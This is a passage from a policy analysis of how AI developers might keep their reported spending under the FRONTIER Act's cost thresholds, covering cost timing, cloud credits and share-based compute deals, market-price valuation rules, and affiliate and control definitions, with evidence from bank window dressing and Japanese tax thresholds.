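The two methods give much closer results for growth. Cottier and colleagues found that since 2016, costs had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year at cloud prices, with a likely range of 2.1 to 3.1, and by a factor of 2.4 a year when amortised. At that pace, a cost estimate doubles in about nine months. If legislators set a threshold using cloud prices and companies reported amortised costs, a typical developer would therefore pass the threshold about nine months late.

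### What "paid or incurred" closes

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, counts amounts "paid or incurred", however the company books them, so it does not spread costs over time by any of these methods. Lab X's chips therefore count at their full $300 million from the month of purchase, whatever useful life its managers assume, and its total stays at $1,400 million.

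Counting the whole price at once catches a growing company early, but it also stops counting the purchase early. The whole price drops out at the first monthly test more than 36 months after the purchase, though the chips may still be running. The table shows how much Lab X would count under each approach, in millions of dollars, if it did not replace the chips.

| Time since Lab X obtained the chips | Purchase price | Depreciation over five years | Rent of $75 million a year |
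|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 300 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 years | 300 | 180 | 225 |
| 3 years and 1 month | 0 | 180 | 225 |
| 5 years | 0 | 180 | 225 |
| 6 years | 0 | 120 | 150 |
| 8 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three approaches count each dollar in 36 monthly tests. Depreciation and rent spread this counting over eight years, while using the purchase price puts it all in the first three.

A laboratory could therefore move in and out of the large tier without changing what it does. Suppose it spends $800 million on other AI development in every 36-month period and buys $300 million of chips every five years. Its 36-month total is $1,100 million for three years after each purchase and $800 million for the next two. If the law counted depreciation instead of the purchase price, the total would always be $980 million, and the laboratory would never be in the large tier. Counting the purchase price works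 better, though it leaves two years in every five uncovered.

Lab X bought its chips on the first day of the period, so the $300 million drops out of the total at the next monthly test. If its other spending holds steady, its relabelled total falls to $1,100 million, and its true total falls from $1,600 million to $1,300 million. Neither is below the threshold. Lab X will probably want newer chips before long, and buying them would raise the total again.

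Counting at purchase also requires Lab X to predict how it will use the chips. It might plan to use half of them to serve customers, count only $150 million, and later use them all for training. The Act does not require the company to correct the figure. Depreciation would at least let it divide each year's charge according to that year's use.

### What a company could still do with dates

The wording leaves some doubt about when a cost counts. The definition covers amounts paid as well as amounts incurred, but a company enters the large tier only if it "incurred" at least $1 billion. In tax law, a business generally incurs the cost of a service when the supplier provides it, even if the business paid earlier. A court might adopt that meaning, but the Act does not require it to.

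Suppose Lab X pays $90 million in December for computing that it will use over the following year. All $90 million counts at the next test if spending counts when it is paid, but almost none does if it counts when the computing is used. Lab X would prefer the second reading while it was trying to stay under the threshold. For a five-year contract paid in advance, it would prefer the first, because the whole price would drop out of the total with almost two years of computing still to use. The July text doesn't require a company to use the same reading for every contract.

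A company that signs a long contract paid in instalments risks having the full amount counted at once. If Lab X signs a binding agreement to rent $500 million of computing over five years, it has arguably incurred the whole cost on the day it signs. A regulator who took that view would put some laboratories over the threshold before they had used any of the computing. This would also remove most of the difference between how renting and buying are counted.

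Delaying invoices should achieve little. If a cloud provider supplies computing in December and bills for it in February, the customer incurred the cost in December, when it came to owe the money. Delaying the delivery itself does lower the total, but it delays the research by just as long. If a laboratory's spending doubles every year, pushing every delivery back by three months lowers its 36-month total by about 16 percent (1 − 2^(−3/12)), and the laboratory crosses the threshold three months later.

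A company could also bring purchases forward, so that they drop out of the total sooner. That would mean buying chips before it needed them, and chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. The tactic makes most sense for a company that expects something else, such as revenue below $50 million, to keep it outside the large tier for a few years.

Leasing is a more practical way to cut the total because it doesn't require disputing dates. A developer that rented the computing hardware for GPT-4 only for the months of the training run would have incurred about $78 million, while one that bought the whole cluster would have incurred about $800 million. The buyer would still own the cluster afterward, but both developers would have the same model, with the same risks.

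### What the largest banks do at the end of the year

The best evidence on how firms respond to a measurement date comes from the world's largest banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, identifies banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. These banks must fund themselves with extra capital, mostly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses.

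In the period researchers have studied most closely, the Committee scored each bank on twelve indicators, such as total exposures, lending to other financial firms and the face value of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). A bank's score is a weighted average of its share of the world total on each indicator, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Ten of the indicators, with almost 87 percent of the weight, came from the bank's balance sheet on the last day of its financial year.

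A bank with a score of 130 basis points or more joins the list and must hold extra capital equal to at least 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight. This requirement rises by at least half a percentage point for every further 100 basis points. Each step is a notch, and a bank needs to score below it on only one day a year to avoid the higher requirement.

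Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, studied 166 banks in the European Union from the end of 2014 to early 2020. They used the banks' quarterly reports to supervisors to estimate each bank's score in September and March, and compared these estimates with its December score. Scores fell at year-end across all the banks, by about 5 basis points on average. They fell by about 4 more at banks that had to report their indicators to the Committee, and by a further 12 at banks on the list. Listed banks' scores therefore fell by about 20 basis points in total, and a few of these banks cut their scores by more than 70.

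A fall of 20 mattered only to banks close to a step, but many were. Up to 13 banks would have faced tougher treatment in at least one year if the Committee had used their September or March scores. Three would have joined the list and ten would have moved to a higher charge. Together they avoided more than €31 billion in extra capital requirements. Several banks' scores repeatedly fell below the same step and rose again by March.

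The estimate is weakened by the fact that a bank's score depends on the size of every other bank. If banks outside Europe also shrank in December, the European banks' scores at other times of year would have been lower than Garcia and colleagues assumed. They tested this by supposing that worldwide totals fell by 15 percent each December, and still found 11 banks that gained. When they also used estimated December scores instead of the reported ones, that number fell to five. However, banks also shrink somewhat at the end of March and September, so the true December dip may be larger than they measured.

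Garcia and colleagues describe an earlier study by Behn and co-authors that looked at about half as many banks in the euro area. It found a smaller year-end fall of 3 basis points for reporting banks and a further 8 for those on the list.

### Whether the capital charge causes the dip

Banks might shrink in December for reasons unrelated to the charge. Their customers may want to hold cash at year-end, and some taxes and levies depend on year-end balances. The ECB (2023) acknowledges that scores based on year-end data reflect seasonal swings in demand as well as window dressing.

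In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tried to separate these causes. They had quarterly data on 70 of the largest banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, so they could see what banks did before the charge began in 2016. They compared banks close to a step, which had the most to gain from a lower score, with banks further away, because a seasonal cause should affect both groups.

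Before 2016 the two groups behaved much alike, but afterwards the banks close to a step cut their derivatives at year-end by significantly more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the total year-end fall in derivatives to the charge. That half had a face value of around €30 trillion, about 5 percent of the world market, though the money at risk was far smaller. They found a similar pattern in repos, a form of very short-term borrowing against securities, but the evidence was weaker.

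The banks' trade associations disagreed. In their *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), the derivatives industry body ISDA and two other groups said that the concern about window dressing did not rest on robust evidence. The study by Naylor and colleagues, which came out three months earlier, is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for derivatives. The industry's objection is stronger for repos and for the half of the fall in derivatives that the charge does not explain.

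### What averaging changes

Using an average removes most of the gain from a brief dip. Suppose a bank's score is 150 all year except in the last week of December, when it falls to 120. A year-end measure would take the bank off the list. The average of its twelve month-end scores is 147.5 and the average of its daily scores is about 149.4, so either average would keep it on.

Evidence from banking suggests that averaging reduces window dressing. Garcia and colleagues cite research on American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, in which much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared once regulators relied more on quarterly averages. Naylor and colleagues cite a comparison involving the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total borrowing. Banks in the European Union could calculate it from their quarter-end positions, while banks elsewhere had to average their daily positions. The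 European banks withdrew significantly more from repo markets at quarter-end.

Bank regulators have been moving towards averages. The Basel Committee proposed them for its scores in March 2024 and completed its amendments against window dressing on 16 October 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026). In the United States, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed in March to use daily or monthly averages for indicators that banks now measure at year-end. It also proposed narrower score bands, so that moving up a band would cost a bank less. At the start of December it was preparing to finalise the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

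The remaining argument is about how often to measure. In its response to the American proposal, ISDA asked for monthly values for derivatives instead of daily ones. Banks regularly cancel contracts that offset each other, and daily figures would include the contracts that build up between cancellations. That is a fair point about what the figures mean, but monthly measurement would also let banks schedule the cancellations just before each measurement.

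The FRONTIER Act totals spending over 36 months, which limits the effect of a brief dip much as an average would. A bank can shrink its balance sheet in December and expand it again in January, but a laboratory cannot reverse salaries it has already paid. The nearest equivalent would be for a supplier to refund $50 million on the last day of the month and bill it again two days later. The Act does not specify whether refunds reduce the total. A company would have to do this every month, and the matching entries would be easy to find in the supplier's books.

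The 36-month period takes longer than a one-year period to catch a company that starts spending quickly. A new laboratory that spends $100 million a month reaches $1 billion after ten months, but would reach the equivalent one-year threshold, $333 million, after four. A one-year test would be easier to manipulate, however, because a company could put its big purchases into alternate years. The 36-month period also keeps a company in the tier for up to three years after it cuts its spending.

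A company might still try to manipulate its spending total for one date in the Act, the day its yearly audit falls due. The July text does not keep a company in the tier after its total drops below $1 billion, so a company just under that line on the due date could argue that it owed no audit. A company close to the threshold could arrange this by postponing one delivery of chips for a few weeks.

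## Cloud credits, discounts and computing paid for in shares

Lab X paid for $250 million of its rented computing with cloud credits, which are given or sold in place of cash and give the holder the right to use a cloud provider's computers up to a stated value. Lab X used the computing for AI development within the 36 months, so changing its label or date would not remove it from the total. But Lab X can still dispute the amount, and could record the computing at zero because it handed over no money.

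### How a laboratory gets computing without paying cash

Cloud providers give many start-ups small credits to win them as customers. Google, for example, has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 each, too little to matter against a $1 billion threshold.

Large laboratories get far more through investment. Suppose a cloud provider buys $250 million of a laboratory's shares, and the laboratory agrees to spend the money on the provider's cloud. The cash returns to the provider as rent, and the laboratory has clearly paid $250 million. The provider could instead give the laboratory $250 million of credits for the same shares. The laboratory would give up the same stake and use the same chips, but its cash spending would be $250 million lower.

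Discounts have a similar effect to credits. If the list price of some computing is $100 million, the provider can invoice the laboratory for $60 million, or invoice it for $100 million and accept $40 million of credits. The laboratory pays $60 million either way, but a law that counted credits at face value would count $60 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. The two companies could therefore lower the counted amount by replacing the credits with a discount.

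Laboratories sometimes get computing without being billed for it. A laboratory inside a large technology group may use its parent's data centres, although the FRONTIER Act would add the parent's spending to the laboratory's because the parent is an affiliate. Governments also grant time on supercomputers. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained the BLOOM language model on a French public supercomputer, using a computing grant worth about €3 million. A much larger grant of this kind might add nothing to a laboratory's reported spending.

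### The investment deals

The best official account of the large deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information. Its staff found contracts that required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". The developers also received discounted computing.

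FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they removed or combined commercially sensitive terms, so the size of the discounts is still secret. Using public figures, they put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. The FTC said the partnerships also involved "substantial non-monetary value exchange", so the investment totals don't cover everything exchanged. Microsoft's filings described its $13 billion as "funding commitments", and a year after the period the FTC studied, Microsoft reported that it had provided $11.6 billion of it.

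Later deals are much larger. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has since invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion, while Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud and chips over a decade. OpenAI's February 2026 funding round included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chip-maker Nvidia, according to *Leaked OpenAI financials show $38.5B loss and compute burn*. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) compiled OpenAI's commitments to its suppliers as of April 2026.

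| Investor and developer | Investment | Developer's commitment to the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion by October 2024 | About $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Microsoft and Nvidia with Anthropic (November 2025) | Up to $15 billion | $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | About $138 billion |
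| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion | About $100 billion |
| AMD and OpenAI (October 2025) | Rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each | About $90 billion |

AMD, another chip-maker, is giving its customer OpenAI rights to AMD shares, released in stages as OpenAI installs its chips and AMD's share price rises. American accounting rules generally treat what a supplier gives its customer as a cut in the price. If OpenAI paid $10 billion for chips and received share rights worth $2 billion, its accounts would therefore show $8 billion. The FRONTIER Act's wording could support either number.

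These companies are too large for the choice to matter much to them. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of Microsoft's services as research and development in 2025. That amount exceeds the top tier's threshold for a 36-month period. But smaller laboratories could sign the same kinds of contract, and a laboratory that rents most of its computing depends heavily on how the law values rent. Dina's (2026) *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* reports that OpenAI spent only $46 million on capital equipment in one quarter.

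### How each side records the credits

A company that pays for a service with its own shares must normally record an expense equal to the shares' value on the date of the deal. A start-up that receives free credits usually records nothing, because it gave nothing for them. The same amount of computing can therefore appear as an expense in one laboratory's accounts but not in another's.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 seem to follow the first pattern. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company lost about $8 billion, excluding a one-off charge and other non-cash items such as Microsoft computing credits. If the credits had to be excluded to reach that figure, OpenAI must have recorded an expense for computing that it did not pay for in cash. A laboratory with accounts like these would struggle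 to persuade a court that it had incurred no cost for the computing.

A provider that accepts shares as payment can record their value as revenue, but it earns no revenue from free credits. A provider paid in shares then accounts for its stake separately from the computing it delivers. Fortune reported that Amazon valued its Anthropic stake at $74.2 billion in an April 2026 filing, after investing about $8 billion. On Anthropic's side, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a loss of about $80 billion to the company revaluing its notes as its share price rose.

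A later change in the price of a laboratory's shares does not change how much AI development anyone did. If a law valued computing by the current price of the shares a laboratory gave for it, $8 billion of computing could be counted as $74 billion. Any rule that used the shares' value would have to fix it at the date of the deal.

### What "paid or incurred" means for a credit

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts "amounts paid or incurred" but has no rule for valuing non-cash payments. A cloud credit has at least four plausible values.

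Suppose Lab X's provider has a list price of $5 per chip-hour, so $250 million of credits buys 50 million chip-hours. Other customers pay $3 an hour on average, and each hour costs the provider $2 to supply. These prices are invented, but their order is realistic, since large customers rarely pay the list price. Lab X's total after relabelling was $1,400 million.

| Way of valuing the credits | Price per chip-hour | Value of the credits | Lab X's total |
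|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $0 | $0 | $1,150 million |
| Provider's cost | $2 | $100 million | $1,250 million |
| Market price | $3 | $150 million | $1,300 million |
| Face value | $5 | $250 million | $1,400 million |

The amount paid in cash is the easiest value to check and also the easiest to manipulate. Face value depends on the provider's list price, which the provider can set as it likes. Lab X probably couldn't calculate a value based on the provider's cost, because the provider would treat that cost as a trade secret. The market price comes closest to what the computing is worth, but someone has to choose which market and which price to use.

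The wording of the Act suggests that the answer depends on what Lab X gave in return for the credits. A company incurs a cost when it comes to owe something, and it can settle a debt with shares as well as money. If Lab X gave shares for the credits, its claim to have paid nothing is about as weak as a claim that paying employees in shares costs nothing. The amount is less clear. Lab X could have rented the computing elsewhere for $150 million, so it would have been foolish to give $250 million of shares for it. The shares were probably worth closer to $150 million.

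If the credits were a gift, Lab X never owed anything, so its spending would most naturally be read as zero. Computing bought with a loan doesn't raise this problem. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon's filings describe a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing. Despite its name, the facility is an ordinary loan, so money that Anthropic borrowed and then spent would count like any other cash.

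Casper and colleagues would count a developer's costs from partnerships as well as purchases, and would allow estimates based on the market value of computing. They compare these to the "fair value" estimates that accountants already make for assets without a clear price. They also argue that the cost of services bought from an outside provider is easy to establish and audit, which is true of cash purchases but much less true of credits.

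### The market-price rule

California and New York legislators had already written a rule that does not depend on what the developer paid. The final text of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), valued a training run at the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as reasonably calculated by the developer. The bill's threshold was $100 million, or $10 million for a large modification of a model it already covered.

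New York's first RAISE Act adapted this wording. The version introduced in the legislature also used average market prices, but the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), changed this to "average published market prices" and counted only the final training run.

Under either bill, a developer would multiply the computing it used by a price, whether it paid cash, received a discount, used credits or owned the chips. Lab X's $250 million of credits would count as $150 million if it had used them all for training runs within the rule. A developer that had negotiated a genuine discount would have to count more than it spent. That seems fair for the sake of consistency, because a model trained at a discount is no safer than one trained at full price.

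The New York wording defined compute cost as the "cost incurred to pay for compute" and covered a developer that had "spent" more than $100 million. A laboratory using free credits could argue that it had incurred no cost and spent nothing. A court would probably reject this argument, because the instruction to use published prices would then have little effect. A clearer law would refer to the value of the computing used.

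#### Which published price

In June 2025 Amazon cut its list price for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips by 44 percent, from about $12 to about $7 per chip-hour. Smaller cloud companies were advertising the same chip for about $3. A training run that used 20 million chip-hours would have cost $140 million at Amazon's new price and $60 million at the smaller companies' price, so it would have exceeded $100 million only at Amazon's.

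Neither bill specified which average to use, and the choice can change the estimated cost of the run. Suppose one large provider rents out 80 percent of all chip-hours at $7 each, and nine small ones rent out the rest at $3. The simple average of the ten prices is $3.40, which puts the run at $68 million. Weighting each price by the hours rented gives $6.20 and a cost of $124 million.

Published prices are also for a different product from the one frontier developers buy. A laboratory training a large model needs many thousands of chips linked by a fast network, usually for months, and it negotiates the price in private. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* (2026). That total does not reveal the price of a chip-hour, so it can't be used in a public average. New York counts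 only published prices, which excludes such deals and makes the average easier to check but usually higher than what large customers pay.

#### Which chip

SB 1047 put a price on a number of operations, but the cost of an operation depends on the chip. For example, a chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10^26 operations, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour. A newer chip that is two and a half times as fast would need about 28 million hours, which would cost $83 million at $3 an hour. A developer that used both kinds of chip could try to price the whole run as if it had used only the newer one.

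The amount of compute used is open to argument. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. A market-price rule for a company's whole development spending would also have to price experiments and failed attempts.

#### At what date

The June 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) used prices "at the time of training". Prices can change during a run that lasts for months, so the later version improved on this by using prices at the start of training. This also let developers know before they began training whether the bill would apply.

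The start date can still change the result. At Amazon's list price, the run of 20 million chip-hours would have cost $240 million if it had begun in May 2025, but $140 million if it had begun in July. A developer might also choose which step counts as the start, since a short trial run often comes before the main one. For a spending trigger that covers 36 months, a single start date would make little sense, so each month's computing would need to be valued at that month's price.

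#### Chips that nobody rents out

Some chips have no independent market. Meta designs chips for its own data centres, and no cloud company publishes a price for them. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through its own cloud, so it sets the published price, and it is also one of Anthropic's main investors. An announcement published by the investor GIC describes Amazon's cloud as Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner. Under a market-price rule, such a supplier could lower its partner's reported spending by cutting the list price, although other customers would then expect to pay less too.

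A developer could estimate a price for its own chip from the rental price of a similar one. If its chip does half as much work in an hour as one that rents for $3 an hour, the estimate would be $1.50 an hour. The estimate depends on which chip and which task the developer uses for the comparison, because a chip can be fast at one kind of calculation and slow at another. Neither bill explained how to make this estimate.

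Both bills left these choices to the developer, subject to reasonableness. Casper and colleagues propose that regulators publish acceptable methods and error margins, and require developers to justify their estimates in an itemised report. Under the California bill, a state agency could have changed the threshold in operations from 2027, but Inside Global Tech notes that it could not have changed the dollar figure, which would only have risen with inflation.

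How much developers would have exploited these gaps is unknown, because neither rule took effect. Even a loose market-price rule would have been stricter than counting only cash. In the invented example, Lab X would have had to count $150 million of computing instead of none, and would have needed a reason to use a lower price.

### Two reasons for signing the same contract

No public evidence suggests that a laboratory has taken cloud credits to stay under an AI threshold. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic in 2023, before American legislators had proposed any spending trigger for AI. These deals have commercial reasons. A young laboratory needs computing before it has much revenue, and the provider gains a large customer and a share of the laboratory's success. The FTC's staff also thought that an investor might stand to lose less when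 the laboratory spends the investment on the investor's own cloud services.

Suppose Lab X had $20 million in the bank when it accepted the credits. It could not have paid for the computing in cash, so the deal looks like ordinary financing. Now suppose it had $500 million and had agreed to sell the provider $250 million of shares for cash, then use the money to rent computing. Its lawyers noticed that the rent would count toward the threshold, so the companies replaced the cash with credits. The final contract could be identical in both cases.

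An investigator could learn why Lab X changed the deal from its cash balance, earlier drafts of the contract and emails about the threshold. But many companies would have had both reasons, and a regulator would need to know about the deal before asking for the drafts. A market-price rule would make the reason irrelevant, because both versions of Lab X would report the same figure.

Switching from cash to credits is also cheap, because Lab X keeps all its researchers and chips and pays mainly for legal work. But the provider has to agree, and it then holds its own record of the credits and the hours Lab X used. A regulator could compare the two companies' records, which is a risk Lab X doesn't face when it relabels staff time.

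Lab X records its $250 million of credits at zero. The full amount was still in the count because the $100 million of computing it had already moved to customer service came from a cluster it rented for cash.

| Item | After relabelling | With credits at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $300 million | $300 million |
| Rented compute | $500 million | $250 million |
| Its own chips | $300 million | $300 million |
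| Data, security and evaluation | $150 million | $150 million |
| Work by a partner laboratory | $150 million | $150 million |
| **Total** | **$1,400 million** | **$1,150 million** |

Lab X has now removed about 28 percent of its original $1,600 million but is still $150 million above the threshold. A company with the same mix of costs and a true total just under $1.39 billion could use these changes to leave the large tier. Of the three changes, valuing the credits at zero removes the most. Whether a court would accept this valuation depends mostly on whether Lab X gave shares in exchange for the credits.

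## Subsidiaries, affiliates and the meaning of control

Lab X has brought its reported total down to $1,150 million by changing labels and valuations. It could remove more by moving spending into another company. If a threshold of $1 billion applied to each company separately, a group that spent $1.6 billion could stay under it by splitting the spending equally between two companies. Most laws prevent this by counting a company together with its affiliates, which are the companies it controls, those that control it, and those under the same controller.

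The same rule can raise a small laboratory's total. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the duties fall on the company that trained the model, but the thresholds include everything its affiliates spend and earn. A laboratory that spends $200 million could therefore be in the top tier if a large technology company controls it. American laws define control in several ways, and who controls a laboratory with unusual ownership depends on the definition used.

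### Who controls a laboratory with two kinds of owner

Suppose a cloud company owns 49 percent of Lab X's ordinary shares and many small investors own the rest. A nonprofit holds a special share that lets it appoint five of the seven directors, and the ordinary shareholders elect the other two. The cloud company has spent $12 billion on AI over 36 months and has more than $5 billion of revenue. Without the cloud company's spending, Lab X's total is $1.6 billion, which puts it only in the large tier. If the cloud company counts as an affiliate, the total is $13.6 billion and Lab X needs an independent verification organisation.

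The simplest test of control is who holds a majority of votes. The cloud company can elect at most two of seven directors, so by this test the nonprofit controls Lab X and the cloud company does not. Accounting rules begin with this test and add a second for companies whose shareholders lack real power. An owner must include such a company in its accounts if it both directs the activities that matter most to the company's finances and has a significant share of the profits or losses. Possibly neither the nonprofit nor the cloud company would have to include Lab X, because the nonprofit has no money at stake and the cloud company, which does, has little power.

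The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 sets a much lower threshold for control. A company controls a bank if it can vote 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares, if it can choose a majority of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that the company has a controlling influence over the bank's management or policies. Under this test, the cloud company and the nonprofit would both control Lab X. The Federal Reserve has also published a list of relationships in which it presumes control, such as when an investor has 5 percent or more of the votes and its dealings with the bank make up at least 10 percent of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses. Rented computing makes up 37.5 percent of Lab X's AI spending, so its main cloud supplier could meet a test like that with a stake as small as 5 percent.

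The Small Business Administration decides which firms are eligible for government help reserved for small businesses. When it judges whether one firm controls another, it counts the power to control even if nobody uses it. Half the votes is enough, and so is a smaller block that is large compared with everyone else's. The cloud company's 49 percent would probably count as control, although the company could point out that the nonprofit appoints most of the board. The agency also considers shared managers, family ties and dependence on a single customer. Under one of its rules, it can find control when a firm's managers start a new firm in the same line of business and the older firm supplies the new one with contracts, money or technical help.

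Tax law groups companies by ownership. For the research credit, two companies count as one taxpayer if one holds more than 50 percent of the other, by votes or by value. Sister companies count as one if the same five or fewer people own more than 50 percent of both, counting only the smaller of each person's two stakes. The cloud company is outside the group because it holds 49 percent of the value and a small part of the voting power. The nonprofit is included as long as its right to appoint directors comes from its share and not from a contract.

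The export-control test counts ownership and ignores voting rights and boards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. For years a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary, a loophole the department said it was closing, according to Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the new Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent would therefore bring a third company under the rule, even if neither controlled it.

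That rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it through 10 January 2027. BIS has meanwhile used a different test for customers who rent advanced chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

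The table applies each test to the two owners, including the test in Ball's 2025 model bill, which defines control as 25 percent of the voting interests, the right to appoint a majority of the board, or any other controlling influence.

| Test | Cloud company with 49 percent | Nonprofit that appoints five of seven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | No | Yes |
| Bank holding companies | Yes | Yes |
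| Small-business rules | Probably | Yes |
| Tax groups (research credit) | No | Yes, if the right comes from its share |
| Export-control 50 percent rule | No | No |
| Ball's draft | Yes | Yes |

Some real AI laboratories have owners like these. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. Anthropic gave a trust the right to choose a majority of its directors and sold large non-voting stakes to cloud companies. Both companies spend enough to exceed the thresholds under any test of control, but smaller developers may have similar backers.

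A low cutoff like 25 percent is harder to escape, but it has drawbacks. A start-up that spent $200 million and sold 30 percent of its voting shares to a cloud company would face the same duties as the largest developers. Investors would also have a reason to stop at 24.9 percent, as investors in American banks often do. The phrase "controlling influence" makes staying under the cutoff less useful, because a regulator can find control at a lower percentage. It also makes it harder for an honest company to know whether the duties apply to it.

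Axios quoted critics of the export rule who feared that companies would lose time tracing ownership. An AI threshold would be less of a burden, because a developer has to trace only its own owners and subsidiaries, not those of every customer. The developer may have more trouble finding out what they spend. If a cloud company that owns 49 percent of Lab X does not publish its AI spending, Lab X cannot calculate its own total.

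### "Through an intermediary"

California's SB 53 defines "affiliate" broadly. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, covers any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The definition in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, is narrower and omits the word "directly". Its first kind of affiliate is an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", and the other two kinds, controlled companies and sister companies, also depend on "such intermediary".

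If Lab X owns a holding company that owns a data company, it controls the data company through an intermediary, the holding company. If Lab X owns the data company directly, there is no intermediary. On a literal reading, the Act would count the data company's spending only in the first case, though Lab X has the same power over it in both.

The gap would matter most for a laboratory with a rich parent. If a technology company that has spent $12 billion on AI owns all of Lab X directly, Lab X's total on the literal reading is $1.6 billion. If it owns Lab X through a holding company, the total is $13.6 billion. The wording is unclear for sister companies. Their parent stands between them and might count as the intermediary, but nobody controls either company "through" it.

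The wording looks like a drafting mistake. The sponsors had no obvious reason to count distant subsidiaries but not close ones, and their summary, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), presents the tiers as totals that include affiliates. A court could therefore read the definition in light of the whole Act. In *King v. Burwell*, a 2015 case about health insurance, the Supreme Court declined to follow the most natural meaning of a phrase because that meaning would have undermined the rest of the law.

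But courts do not always repair Congress's mistakes. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to supply a word that Congress had apparently left out of the bankruptcy code, and told Congress to amend the law if it wanted a different result. A company facing fines of $1 million a day could also argue that it had no fair warning. A court would probably include direct subsidiaries, since otherwise the definition would miss the most common form of corporate group. Until a court ruled, though, a developer could leave them out with a defensible legal argument.

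Lab X would gain little from the gap if it paid the subsidiary's bills, because money it gives a subsidiary to spend on AI is arguably an amount "paid or incurred" by Lab X, whatever the subsidiary's status. A directly owned subsidiary is more useful if it has its own money from customers, lenders or outside investors.

Neither SB 53 nor the July text defines control. A judge might borrow the definition in federal securities rules, which describe affiliates in almost the same words and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, contracts or otherwise. The nonprofit in the example would have that power. The cloud company might have it too, if its contract let it veto budgets or new models, so deciding who has control would depend on documents that the public rarely sees.

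The July text also has no rule for payments inside a group. If Lab X pays a subsidiary $50 million to test models and the subsidiary spends it on wages, each company has incurred $50 million. Accountants cancel such payments when they combine a group's accounts. The Act requires developers to add up what the affiliates "collectively" incurred but does not require them to cancel these payments, though a company would certainly do so.

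The problem predates the July bill, since the June discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), contained the same definition. Neither Trahan's November announcement of her revised bill, carried by Targeted News Service, nor the comparison of the bills by Hashim and colleagues mentions affiliates, so it is uncertain whether the revision fixes the wording. It would be easy to fix with the phrase "directly or indirectly" from SB 53 and the definition of control from Ball's draft.

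### Japanese companies that split to look small

The best direct evidence that groups split up to stay under a threshold comes from Japan, which introduced a 3 percent value-added tax in April 1989. A company normally pays the tax it collected from customers minus the tax it paid on its purchases. Japan let companies with sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) use a simpler method that assumed purchases worth 80 percent of sales, so they paid 0.6 percent of their sales regardless of what they actually bought.

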